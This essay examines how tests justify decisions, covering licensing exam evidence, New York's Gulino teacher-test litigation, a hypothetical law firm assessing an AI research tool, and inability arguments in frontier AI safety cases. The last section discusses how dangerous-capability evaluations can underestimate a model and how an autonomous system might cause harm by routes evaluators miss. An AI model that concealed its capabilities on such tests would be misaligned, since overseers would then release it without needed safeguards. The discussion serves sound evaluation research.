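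The medical results make it more plausible that the knowledge on the examination bears on whether patients live, which is the assumption in Kane's argument that content evidence alone supports least. But they also raise a different problem for the argument. Among doctors who had passed, the relationship between scores and patient deaths is gradual, so it does not identify a score at which a doctor becomes ready to practise. Abulela and colleagues did not look for such a score. The 2014 study nonetheless concludes that the examination screens candidates for a licence effectively, although its data include no one who failed.

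If the same slope continued below the passing score, a doctor two standard deviations below the average would have patients with about 13 per cent higher odds of death. In the Pennsylvania sample, 3.0 per cent of those patients would die instead of 2.7 per cent. Three or four extra deaths per thousand patients is a real harm, but probably a smaller one than most people would expect from an unqualified doctor. The claim that the competencies are necessary implies that outcomes get sharply worse once a doctor knows too little to recognise what is wrong. Such a drop may well exist, but studies of licensed doctors cannot detect it because it would lie below the passing score.

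For lawyers, at least, researchers can observe some people who would have failed under a stricter standard, because passing scores differ between states and change over time. Somebody who scores 135 on the MBE can meet New York's standard and miss Nevada's. When California lowered its passing score from 144 to 139, it began to admit people it would have rejected a year earlier. Researchers could compare their work with that of colleagues who scored just above 144. They would still need a better measure of legal work than ratings by chosen colleagues, and they would learn only about candidates within five points of the old passing score, for whom the case for exclusion was weakest.

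## A teacher licensing test in court

Most licensing boards decide for themselves whether their content evidence is good enough, but in New York judges decided. In November 1996 a group of Black and Latino teachers, including Elsa Gulino, sued the New York City Board of Education and the State Education Department over the general-knowledge tests that teachers had to pass for a permanent licence. The litigation spanned more than two decades and three versions of the exam (Croft, 2017, *Understanding Gulino*). The courts rejected two versions and accepted the third. Each time the dispute was over how the developers had chosen the content, not how well the people who passed went on to teach.

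The state introduced the first version, the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST), in 1993. The LAST had multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, history and social science, the arts, and communication, plus an essay. Other exams covered teaching skills and the candidate's own subject. The state created the LAST because a state task force had concluded in 1988 that every teacher needs a basic understanding of the liberal arts and sciences. The state hired a commercial test developer, National Evaluation Systems (NES), to turn that conclusion into an exam.

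Between 1993 and 1999, the average pass rate on the test was 91 to 94 per cent for white candidates, 51 to 62 per cent for African American candidates and 47 to 55 per cent for Latino candidates. These figures come from *Gulino v. New York State Education Department* (2006), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

### When the law asks for validation

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, and plaintiffs do not have to prove intent. They can begin by showing that a test excludes one group much more than another. Federal agencies generally treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the best-performing group's rate as a sign of such a gap. On the LAST, both minority groups passed at between a half and just over two-thirds of the white rate. The employer must then prove that the test is job related. If it does,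 the plaintiffs can still win by identifying another selection method that would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer people from their group.

To be job related, a test must be "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". The courts also allow employers to meet this standard with properly gathered content evidence, even though the wording seems to require criterion evidence.

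The trial judge, Constance Baker Motley, found in 2003 that nobody had properly validated the LAST, but she upheld it because she thought it was plainly related to teaching. She reasoned that teachers who cannot write a coherent essay may pass the weakness on to their pupils. The Second Circuit called this observation eminently reasonable but overturned her decision. An employer can do without validation only in the unusual cases where a requirement is obviously related to the job, and the court did not consider a standardized test of general knowledge to be such a requirement.

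Motley had also assumed that most of the plaintiffs would have passed but for the essay, but the score data did not support this. In many years Black and Latino candidates averaged below the passing score on other sections too, and two of the plaintiffs had passed the essay but failed the exam. Because a high score on one section could offset a low score on another, the essay alone could never explain why a group failed. Even a perfect justification for the essay would therefore not have justified the rest of the exam.

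The appeals court sent the case back for a new decision and dismissed the state as a defendant because the state did not employ the teachers. The city's board remained liable even though state law had required it to use the test.

### Content and construct in the Uniform Guidelines

The courts relied on experts and on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, to judge a validation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008), an employer may rely on criterion, content or construct studies. A content study must show that the test's content is representative of important aspects of job performance. A typing test for typists is an easy case because candidates perform the same task they would do at work.

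The Guidelines do not allow content evidence as the main support for a test that depends on inferences about mental processes. The section with this rule, *Technical standards for content validity studies*, lists intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership and spatial ability as examples. It also rules out content evidence for tests of knowledge and skills that employees are expected to learn on the job.

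Traits are refused because testing for them relies on two connections that experts cannot observe by comparing the questions with the job. If a test claims to measure judgment, the employer has to infer judgment from the answers, and then infer that people with more of it do the work better. The Second Circuit had given another reason in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a case brought by New York City police officers. Tests of very general qualities often favour people familiar with the dominant culture, so using them without proof that they predict performance could prolong the effects of past discrimination.

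An employer whose test falls on the construct side faces a much harder task. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for construct validity studies* requires an extensive and arduous series of studies, including criterion studies. Construct validation in this legal sense is more demanding than what measurement specialists call construct evidence, because it includes data on how people perform at work. An employer without such data can hardly win this way. The *Guardians* court wrote that content validation is "generally feasible while construct validation is frequently impossible", and that the choice between them often decides who wins the lawsuit.

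The same court thought the line in the Guidelines was too sharp. It placed abilities on a continuum from very specific to very general. It allowed content evidence for fairly general abilities if they were the most observable ones that mattered for the job, but required stronger evidence the more general the ability was. This rule mattered for New York's second test, the LAST-2, which replaced the first in 2004. Judge Kimba Wood of the federal district court read several of the papers herself. Wood (2015) explains in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* that the passages were about topics such as mathematics and art, but that answering the questions seemed to take little outside knowledge. The questions mainly tested reading comprehension, logical thinking and problem solving, which many jobs require. Wood let the board rely on content evidence but held the board to a strict standard.

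The Guidelines may soon lose most of their force. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, submitted a rule for White House review in October 2026 that would withdraw the Guidelines' interpretive parts, with a planned effective date in January 2027. Earlier that year, the Justice Department had concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional to the extent that they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone. Withdrawing them would not by itself end such liability, which comes from the statute. It also would not erase the *Guardians* criteria, which are case law.

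### Five criteria

*Guardians* set out five conditions that a test must meet when an employer defends it on the basis of its content. The developers must have carried out a suitable job analysis and used reasonable competence in constructing the test. The test's content must be related to the content of the job and representative of it. The scoring system must usefully select the applicants who can do the job better. The court considered the first two conditions particularly important because it judged validity by how carefully the validation was done.

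In December 2012, Wood held in *Gulino v. Board of Education of the City School District* that the first LAST failed all five (Wood, 2012). Her June 2015 decision on the LAST-2 focused on the job analysis.

A job analysis lists a job's tasks, the importance of each, and the level of knowledge and skill each requires. It is the employment-law counterpart of the practice analysis behind a bar examination. For the Core Battery, an earlier New York exam for teachers, the developer identified 83 tasks important to the jobs of all teachers, along with six core functions. Motley upheld that exam in 2003, and the plaintiffs did not appeal her finding that it was job related.

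NES had no such list for the LAST. Its representatives testified that the company had intended to analyse teachers' tasks before drafting the topics, but they did not know whether it had done so. They said the company had collected materials from schools and colleges and interviewed deans, but they could not recall details or describe how any of this had led to the topics. NES had kept none of the materials, although its contract with the state required it to keep validation records.

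NES did have ratings of the topics from 554 of the 800 teachers and 230 of the 400 education faculty members it had asked. On a scale from 1 (no importance) to 5 (very great importance), the topics averaged 3.83 and the lowest got 3.08. Wood acknowledged that the company had made some effort to find knowledge that matters to teaching. But without a list of tasks, she could not tell whether the topics were relevant to work that all teachers must do.

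The LAST-2 was much better documented than the first test, and the records made it possible to see that the central step, a job analysis, was missing. NES and the state kept records of the test's development, and a manager at the company that later bought NES described the process in a sworn declaration. These records showed that NES had built the test from a revision of the first test's framework and from descriptions of liberal arts courses required at New York colleges. The manager also said that the company had consulted regulations and other material on teachers' work. Wood found no further evidence of this and wrote that such reading would in any case fall far short of a job analysis.

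Reasonable competence in construction covers how the developer writes, reviews and tries out the questions. For the first LAST, two committees of 22 educators each, one checking for bias and one checking content, saw only 80 of the 350 questions in the bank. Education students tried some of the questions in short trial papers. For the LAST-2, both committees reviewed the newly written questions, and NES tried questions on volunteers and as unscored items in the live exam. This process was more careful, but it could not make up for an unsupported choice of topics, because a committee can find an ambiguous question about mathematical reasoning without knowing whether a kindergarten teacher needs that kind of reasoning.

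Test content is job-related if it matters at work, while representativeness is how much of the important work the test covers. A spelling test for teachers would be job-related but not representative. The LAST could leave out teaching methods because candidates took separate exams in those. But at the time of the LAST-2, candidates had to pass each exam separately, so a high score in teaching skills could not make up for failing the liberal arts exam. Kane would have had reason to object, since he advised adding up the scores on the parts of a bar examination. An exam that can exclude a candidate by itself must be related closely enough to the job to justify the exclusion.

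The same two committees recommended passing scores for the first LAST. Members estimated what percentage of test-takers would answer each question correctly and what the average essay score would be. One committee recommended 48 and the other 38, and the state's education commissioner chose 38. After a review in 1997 and 1998, a new committee recommended 44, and the commissioner chose 43. An estimate of how test-takers will do does not establish how much a teacher needs to know, so it is a weak basis for a claim about competence.

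The panel for the LAST-2 answered a better question. Its members imagined a person with just enough knowledge and skill for the job and estimated how many test questions that person would answer correctly. James Outtz, the neutral expert appointed by the court, called this a typical procedure. It still depends on the earlier steps, because nobody can say how much liberal arts knowledge is just enough for teaching without knowing what teachers use it for.

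### Endorsement after the fact

Both tests had support from experts, including committees that had approved the topics and practitioners who had rated them as important. In the LAST-2 proceedings, the board's own expert, Chad Buckendahl, argued that a job analysis could be acceptable even if the developer had not identified job tasks. Wood was not persuaded. She found that NES had started from the "unproved assumption" that specific parts of the liberal arts were critical to teaching and had then worked out how to test for them.

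The surveys for the LAST-2 show why approval at that stage adds so little. NES asked educators to rate the importance of objectives such as using mathematical reasoning to reach logical conclusions. Few people in education would call that unimportant, and respondents rated every objective at least somewhat important. NES also asked how well the objectives as a whole represented the liberal arts knowledge that the job requires, which assumed that the job requires such knowledge. A respondent who thought a good primary teacher could manage without most of it had no obvious place to say so.

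The samples were also small. Of 500 teachers surveyed, 320 replied, including 24 African American and ten Latino teachers. Only 45 of 181 faculty members replied. Wood contrasted this with a firefighter survey in Buffalo, which went to 5,934 people and received 2,502 replies. A larger sample would have made the average ratings more precise, but it would not have solved the main problem, which was that nobody had derived the list being rated from the work itself.

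The Second Circuit ruled in 2006 that a test can survive a legal challenge even if documents are missing. First-hand accounts from the developers or the considered opinions of experts may be enough in some circumstances, though the burden is heavy. Witnesses can make up for a lost record of an analysis only if somebody carried out the analysis.

| Test | Account of the work behind it | Evidence of how the developer chose the content | Ruling |
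|---|---|---|---|
| Core Battery | 83 tasks and six core functions of teachers | A task analysis | Job related, 2003 |
| LAST | None that anybody could confirm | Survey ratings and vague testimony; source materials lost | Not job related, December 2012 |
| LAST-2 | None | A documented framework, based on the first LAST and college course requirements | Not job related, June 2015 |
| Academic Literacy Skills Test | New standards for teaching and curriculum, adopted in 2010 | The published standards | Job related, August 2015 |

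Content evidence for a gate depends on the order of the work. The test developer first describes the activity the decision is about, then derives the tasks from that description and keeps a record that lets an outsider follow each step. For a dangerous-capability test, this description is a threat model, an account of how somebody would use the system to do harm. Evaluators who start with a convenient set of questions and then ask specialists whether the questions seem important repeat NES's mistake, even if the specialists are eminent.

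### The literacy test

The state's next exam was the Academic Literacy Skills Test (ALST). The Southern District of New York upheld it in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (2015), two months after rejecting the LAST-2. The court held that the ALST, unlike the LAST, qualified as job related. It attributed the difference to new federal and state standards for teaching and curriculum, which New York had adopted in 2010 in connection with its application to Race to the Top, a federal education programme.

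The results differed because the tests had different starting points. The abilities they tested overlapped, since Wood read the LAST-2 as largely a test of reading comprehension and reasoning, and a literacy test must cover some of the same ground. Published standards for teaching and curriculum describe the job before a test is written, so others can compare the test with that description. The LAST's developers had only a general belief about educated teachers and a set of college course requirements.

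The standards could also be called opinion, since they set out what officials want teachers to do and can be written without observing a classroom. They differ from the 1988 task force's official view of what teachers need partly in detail, because a recommendation of liberal learning does not say which parts of it a teacher will use. They also differ partly in authority. A state that runs a school system can make teaching literacy part of the job by requiring it, but nobody has similar authority over the steps of an attack. An agency's declaration cannot make an account of how people build a weapon correct, so a derivation from an official document would prove less there.

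### Legality and truth

The rulings answer a legal question. If all groups had passed the LAST at the same rate, the plaintiffs would have had no such case, and New York could have kept using an exam with the same faults. The board, as the employer, also had to prove that the exam was connected with teaching. It lost because it had not done so, and the plaintiffs did not have to disprove a connection. Wood acknowledged that all teachers may need to understand certain areas of the liberal arts, but wrote that "the Court is not permitted to simply intuit that fact".

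By the same reasoning, the ruling in favour of the ALST does not show that it picked better teachers. The test passed without outcome data, which had also been missing when the other tests failed. The fifth *Guardians* criterion refers to applicants who can do the job better, but a court can accept that a test meets it by following the reasoning from the job to the passing score. Deriving a test carefully from the job makes it more likely to measure something useful, but cannot show how strongly scores relate to good teaching.

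New York City was so short of teachers that many people who lost their licences for failing the Core Battery stayed in the same classrooms as full-time substitutes, with lower pay and no seniority. The city therefore had an unusual chance, which bar examiners lack, to observe people from both sides of the cutoff at work at the same time. A comparison would have been imperfect, because principals presumably kept the people they thought were coping, shortages are usually worst in the most difficult schools, and a pupil's progress depends on much besides one teacher. It could still have provided direct evidence about people below the passing score, but the Board of Education relied on a content defence.

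## A law firm deciding whether to use a legal research tool

Unlike a licensing board, a law firm considering an AI research tool can run it on the firm's own files and check the results before relying on it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies Kane's approach to such a decision. The case is constructed and its local results are hypothetical, so it illustrates a way of reasoning and is not evidence about any product.

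In the example, a developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a language model. The benchmark supplies the materials needed for each question and marks the response against a reference answer. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product built on that model. The product would take a lawyer's research request, search the firm's legal database and draft a one-page memo, which a lawyer would check line by line before it left the firm. The group would allow requests only about whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee is likely to be owed.

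Good studies could support every step of a tempting argument for using the tool and still leave its conclusion unsupported. The argument is that the model reasons well about law, so the product will draft good memos, and lawyers will catch the few mistakes.

### Where two studies have to meet

Reynolds writes his main claim as a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is good enough for its intended use. C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference, C₁ followed by C₂. Evidence can be good enough for each inference separately but not for the two together, because the first study's conclusion may not match the second's starting point. This mismatch is easy to miss when the same words are used for both. The developer tests "the model" on "legal tasks" and the firm uses "the model" for "legal tasks", but the model and the tasks are different in each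 case.

To expose such gaps, Reynolds describes the start and end of each inference under five headings.

| | Developer's benchmark | Firm's intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build of the model | The model plus database, search settings, prompts and a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | Questions written to set templates | Two kinds of request from the firm's log |
| Conditions | Materials supplied, fixed prompt and scorer | Live search, written review instructions |
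| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

All five differ here. A difference does not make the inference false, but someone has to supply separate evidence that it is harmless. A product name is not enough to identify the object, because a model connected to a database can make mistakes that the model alone could not. The rule for including cases defines the population, so a study of routine employment law files does not cover urgent or novel ones. Conditions such as the database or the instructions to reviewers can change the error rate even when everything else stays the same.

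Benchmark accuracy and the probability of a bad memo are easy to confuse because both run from zero to one. A 0.10 rise in the first does not imply a 0.10 fall in the second, and only a study that measures both can show how they are related. The period covered also matters because vendors update models and databases, often without changing the product's name.

### The omitted case

Reynolds gives an example of two true findings that can't be combined to estimate how many memos will be bad. A model answers 90 per cent of new benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers who follow a written review procedure catch 99 per cent of the fabricated citations in a product's drafts. An estimate of one bad memo in a thousand would be valid only if 10 per cent of drafts were wrong and lawyers caught 99 per cent of all errors. Neither finding establishes this, because the first is about benchmark questions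 rather than drafts and the second covers only fabricated citations.

Suppose the product fails to find a controlling case, one the court would have to follow, on 20 per cent of requests. Nothing in the remaining citations shows that a case is missing, and the procedure does not tell lawyers to do their own search, so 200 memos in a thousand have a serious defect. Both findings are still true, because the benchmark never tested searching and the review study counted only fabricated citations. The firm could have lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request before they see the product's draft, and then count omissions as well as fabrications.

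Vendors of real legal research tools have made a similar leap, inferring what a tool's answers would be like from how they had built it. Their products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model to write from. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

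Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* using 202 queries on US law, which they wrote or collected and registered publicly before testing. They graded the responses by hand and counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one query in six, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. GPT-4, a general model working without a legal database, hallucinated on 43 per cent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval from a legal database probably reduced hallucinations, but by less than the advertisements claimed.

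One Lexis+ AI response gave a rule that let police search a car when the driver could not produce identity documents, and linked to the California case that had overturned the rule. The citation was real and the link worked, so the advertisement was accurate in a narrow sense. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and read the source to notice them.

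Reynolds also treats the study's figures on incomplete answers as a real example of the omitted-authority problem. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the queries. These figures match the problem only loosely, because the study defined an incomplete answer as a refusal or a correct statement without a citation, and a lawyer can see both. The study counted an answer as correct if what it said was right, even if it left something out, so it could have missed some of the silent omissions in Reynolds's example.

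The figures are also old, since the researchers ran the queries between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second-generation tool after they had tested the first. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out. The rates don't estimate how often any particular firm would get a bad answer, because the queries were not a random sample of lawyers' requests. About a tenth contained a deliberate mistake about the law, and others tested weaknesses already known from general chatbots. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that both vendors disputed the findings and that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate.

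The same article describes a more recent case, *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found in April 2026 that a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool, cited real authorities but contained false quotations. The lawyer had left the checking to staff. One case can't establish an error rate, but this one shows that a real citation can accompany a false claim and that a firm's actual review may be weaker than its stated procedure.

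A newer study, *VLAIR* by the benchmarking company Vals AI, put 200 US research questions to four other AI products in July 2025. The products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 per cent. These scores do not show that legal tools have improved since 2024, when Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of queries accurately, because the products and questions were different and the newer score gives partial credit and includes marks for readability. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent. Vals AI also allowed vendors to withdraw before publication, and it did not test lawyers reviewing AI drafts, which is how the Ontario firm would work.

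### When the studies meet and the prediction still fails

Besides a match on all five headings, Reynolds sets two conditions for one study to support the next. The studies' assumptions must be compatible, including those about any factor that changes the size of an effect. Evaluators must also carry forward the uncertainty in each study and any overlap in their evidence.

He illustrates the condition on assumptions with several systems that answer the same requests. In one study, benchmark scores predict how often each system produces a defective draft. In another, reviewers catch 90 per cent of the defective drafts from all the systems combined. Both studies use the same systems, requests and definition of a defect. But the high-scoring systems mostly fail by omitting an authority, which reviewers tend to miss, while the low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which reviewers catch.

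Reynolds gives only the 90 per cent average, but the share of defective drafts that reviewers catch can differ greatly between systems. Suppose that on 100 requests a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts and a low-scoring system produces 40. Reviewers catch 5 of the 10 and all of the 40, or 45 out of 50, which is 90 per cent. If the firm applied that average to each system, it would expect one defective memo to get past review from the high scorer and four from the low scorer. In fact, five would get through from the high scorer and none from the low scorer, so the firm would choose the wrong system.

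Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the outcome for the draft and Z the outcome after review, all for the requests the firm cares about. The prediction the firm needs is:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes d

In words, take each possible draft outcome, multiply its probability at a given benchmark score by the probability of the final outcome for such a draft from such a system, and add the results. The benchmark study supplies P(D | B). The review study supplies only P(Z | D), which ignores the system that wrote the draft. Using it in place of P(Z | D, B) is justified if:

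Z ⊥ B | D

This is conditional independence, which requires that once we know whether the draft was defective, the benchmark score adds no information about whether the final memo will be. The example violates this requirement, because a defective draft has a 50 per cent chance of getting through review if it comes from the high scorer and no chance if it comes from the low scorer. Without independence, the prediction could be right only if the errors happened to cancel out.

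Reynolds accepts that recording omissions and inventions separately, rather than under the vague outcome "defective draft", would have revealed a mismatch under the outcome heading and repaired the argument. The kind of failure an evaluator finds depends on how finely the studies describe their outcomes. But somebody has to suspect that the two errors behave differently before they think of separating them, and comparing headings gives them no reason to suspect it.

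The repair also requires data that developers often leave out of their reports. Reynolds cites a dataset of 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Gains and losses offset each other, so the median change in a model's average score was under one percentage point, even though the typical change on individual questions was nearly seven points. A firm that sees only the average cannot tell whether the losses fall on the kind of question it cares about. The condition on overlapping evidence also applies here, because the 32 comparisons share questions and related models and so provide less evidence than 32 independent findings would.

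### Composition, convergence and replacement

A firm that cites both a benchmark and its own study may be relating the two in any of three ways, and Reynolds thinks people confuse these ways.

In composition, the conclusion of one study is a premise of the next. Here, one study shows that benchmark scores predict defects in drafts, and the next shows that defects in drafts predict defects after review. Only composition connects the benchmark result to the quality of the final memo, and it requires the five matches and both further conditions.

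Convergence means that separate pieces of evidence support the same claim without depending on each other's results. A benchmark and an expert's assessment might both suggest that a model reasons well about law. Their agreement makes the claim more likely, but by less if the expert and the benchmark's designers worked from the same materials. The agreement still doesn't show how often the product omits a case.

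In replacement, workplace evidence makes the benchmark unnecessary for the decision. If the Ontario firm tests the product on its own requests and counts the defects in the reviewed memos, it has direct evidence about its planned use, and its conclusion would be equally strong without the developer's published score.

Such a study therefore cannot validate the benchmark. The firm tests one product, and the underlying model's benchmark score is the same for every request, so the score cannot explain why some memos are defective and others aren't. To find out whether scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests and compare them. The sample size would then be the number of systems, no matter how many requests each one answers.

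### What the firm's own sample can justify

Reynolds's design for the firm uses 200 requests of each kind, each from a different, later client file not used to set up the product. Two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request before the product drafts anything. The product then drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with irrelevant but similar-looking cases inserted near the top of the search results. Different lawyers review the two versions, and scorers grade each memo before and after review without knowing which version it is.

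A memo is defective if a citation leads nowhere (a dead citation), a cited passage does not support its claim, or a controlling authority is missing. The firm decides in advance to accept a defect rate of up to 3 per cent. It counts a use as supported if the 95 per cent upper bound on the defect rate is below 3 per cent and no dead citation gets through review. It counts the use as defeated if the lower bound is above 3 per cent or a dead citation gets through, and as unresolved otherwise.

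| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Dead citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper, 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper, 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower, 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
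| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower, 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

Given these invented results, the firm could use the product for termination clauses, with full review, as long as it kept the same model, database and procedure. The firm could not use the product for reasonable notice, send out unreviewed drafts or assume that another office would get the same results. If the model were updated, the firm would need new evidence about its drafts.

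The table also shows why the firm has to measure how well review works instead of assuming it does. Under normal search, review reduced the defective memos from 38 to 1 for termination clauses but only from 52 to 18 for reasonable notice. Pooling the two would have given 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75 per cent, and the firm would have rejected the tool for termination clauses, a use its rule supports. If termination clauses had made up most of the sample, pooling could have led the firm to approve the tool for both.

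The verdicts are less certain than they look. In the first two rows, a single extra defective memo makes the difference between "supported" and "unresolved". Reynolds attributes this partly to the cautious method of calculating the bound. Even with no dead citations in 200 memos, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent. The firm's own lawyers also write the list of cases used to judge the memos, so if they overlook a case, the study will count a memo without it as sound.

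Even with a supported result, the firm would still have to compare the product with alternatives, such as search suggestions alone or no AI, before deciding. The 400 requests include no memos that lawyers wrote unaided, so the firm cannot tell from them whether the product makes its work better or worse. It would also need separate evidence to link defective memos to clients losing cases.

Few firms have the resources for the whole design. Reynolds accepts lighter checks, such as an audit of some closed files and a trial period in which lawyers do not rely on the drafts, if the firm restricts its use of the tool accordingly.

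### Whether this adds anything to Kane

Reynolds seems to have renamed part of Kane's method, because a complete argument made by that method would already include the assumption that one study ends where the next begins.

Reynolds largely concedes this. He says that his principle does not fill a gap in Kane's framework, which has room for all these assumptions. But he answers that the weakest-link rule assumes the inferences form a chain. If they don't, strengthening the weakest one will not help. Whether they form a chain deserves a separate check in AI because different organisations produce the evidence and none of them can observe the whole argument. The developer knows what it tested but not how lawyers at the firm review memos, while the firm sees its own requests but may not hear that the model has changed.

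That is a reasonable defence of the audit, which is mostly a checklist. It makes one kind of mistake easier to find without requiring evaluators to settle what "legal reasoning" is, a question on which Freiesleben thinks argument-based validity offers too little. Reynolds does not claim to have shown that the audit improves evaluators' decisions, and he recommends a study to find out. Evaluators still need knowledge of the work to suspect, for example, that good systems make errors that are harder to see, and this is as hard as it was under Kane's approach.

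### Where the firm's solution stops

The firm avoids most of these difficulties by reading its memos instead of proving that a benchmark score carries over to them. This works because failures are fairly common, appear quickly and do little harm during the trial. The 18 defective memos on reasonable notice took up some lawyers' time, but no client has to receive them.

A gate against catastrophic misuse has no such sample. If evaluators observe no failures in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, and it may not be possible to run them safely. Reynolds acknowledges that direct estimation can be impractical for rare harms. He recommends stress tests, secure audits, analysis of how much the conclusion depends on doubtful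 assumptions, and narrower permission to use the system, with the untested links recorded as conditional. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore have to rely on composition, and need evidence for every link between a proxy task and the harm they want to prevent.

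## An argument that a model cannot cause harm, reviewed by outsiders

Unlike the Ontario law firm, which could count its defective memos, a developer that wants to show a model cannot cause a catastrophe has nothing to count. It usually relies instead on an inability claim, which is a claim that a system cannot do a specified harmful thing because it failed to do it on tests. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability as a lack of capability "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from control, where existing safeguards would stop the model, and from trustworthiness, where the model could do harm but reliably behaves well. They consider inability the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and wrote that most developers at the time relied on it, sometimes without stating it.

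Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets levels of capability at which a model could pose a serious risk without safeguards. If an assessment shows that a model has reached none of these levels, Google treats the risk of deploying it as acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities that a severe scenario requires.

### From failed attempts to inability

The reasoning has two premises:

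1. If the model could cause the harm, it could do the test task.
2. The model cannot do the test task.

The argument's first premise is that the task is necessary for the harm, and its second is that the model cannot do the task. If both are true, the model cannot cause the harm, so any mistake must be in a premise. The first premise is the kind of claim Kane made for lawyers' critical competencies. The second goes beyond what evaluators observe, which is only a number of failed attempts.

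The argument depends on the model failing a test task, so the task should be easier than causing the harm. A model that fails a harder task may still be able to cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues therefore start with the "easiest" ways of causing harm, since a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage anything harder. Adding difficult tasks can make a test look more rigorous while making a failure less informative. However, better models soon pass the easy tasks. The developer can then no longer use the argument, but still hasn't learned that the model is dangerous, because the ability to do a task can be necessary for causing a harm without being sufficient. Google makes this point about its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

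### When a low score opens the gate

A bar examiner also infers a lack of ability from a low score, but then keeps the candidate out. If the candidate knows the law and was simply ill that day, the mistake is unfair to the candidate but doesn't harm clients. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score lets the model through, so underestimating its ability is the dangerous error.

| | Score too low | Score too high |
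|---|---|---|
| Licensing examination | The board rejects a competent candidate | The board licenses an incompetent one |
| Test for dangerous capability | The developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs | The developer delays or restricts a harmless model |

Many ordinary faults in testing an AI system lower its score, such as a missing tool, confusing instructions, or evaluators running out of time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) mathematically models test results as a lower bound on a capability that nobody observes directly. In one case, the chance of detecting a danger drops to one in ten above a certain level, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design new tests. Above that level, the estimate falls increasingly far below the true capability.

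A licensing board has no stake in a candidate's success, but an AI developer often runs the test itself and benefits when the model fails. Even an honest developer can get the answer it prefers by ending the search when nothing turns up. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative.

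### Three assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. They identify three assumptions for existing models: that evaluators have considered every way the system could cause harm, that the system must be able to succeed at the proxy task to cause the harm, and that elicitation was adequate. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. How far a developer can justify each assumption depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model acting on its own.

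| Assumption | Misuse by people | The model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models are complete | May be justifiable if evaluators can find every route that attackers could find, which is hard when the attacker may be a state | Much harder, because the system may notice routes that people do not |
| The proxy task is necessary | May be justifiable if evaluators understand the routes as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it |
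| Elicitation is adequate | May be justifiable if evaluators have better access than users, such as a version without safety training | No clear way to justify it, because evaluators must get close to the true limit of the model's ability |

The claim that causing harm requires competence at the proxy task is easier to defend for misuse, because a person still plans or carries out part of the harm and evaluators know a good deal about how people do such things. That knowledge can mislead them about an autonomous system. People learn which abilities depend on others mostly by watching other people, whose abilities develop in a fairly regular order. A pocket calculator can do long division but can't count the apples in a picture, which children learn to do before they can divide. Barnett and Thiergart warn that an AI system may exploit a weakness in "inhuman ways" that require no competence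 at the proxy task. Kane's argument avoids this difficulty because everyone who takes the bar examination is human.

Developers also use tests of a current model to judge whether its successor will be safe. Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind that practice, including that some weaker capability always appears before the dangerous one and that the gap between them is long enough for evaluators to notice. They think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously, because no method exists for predicting the order in which capabilities will appear.

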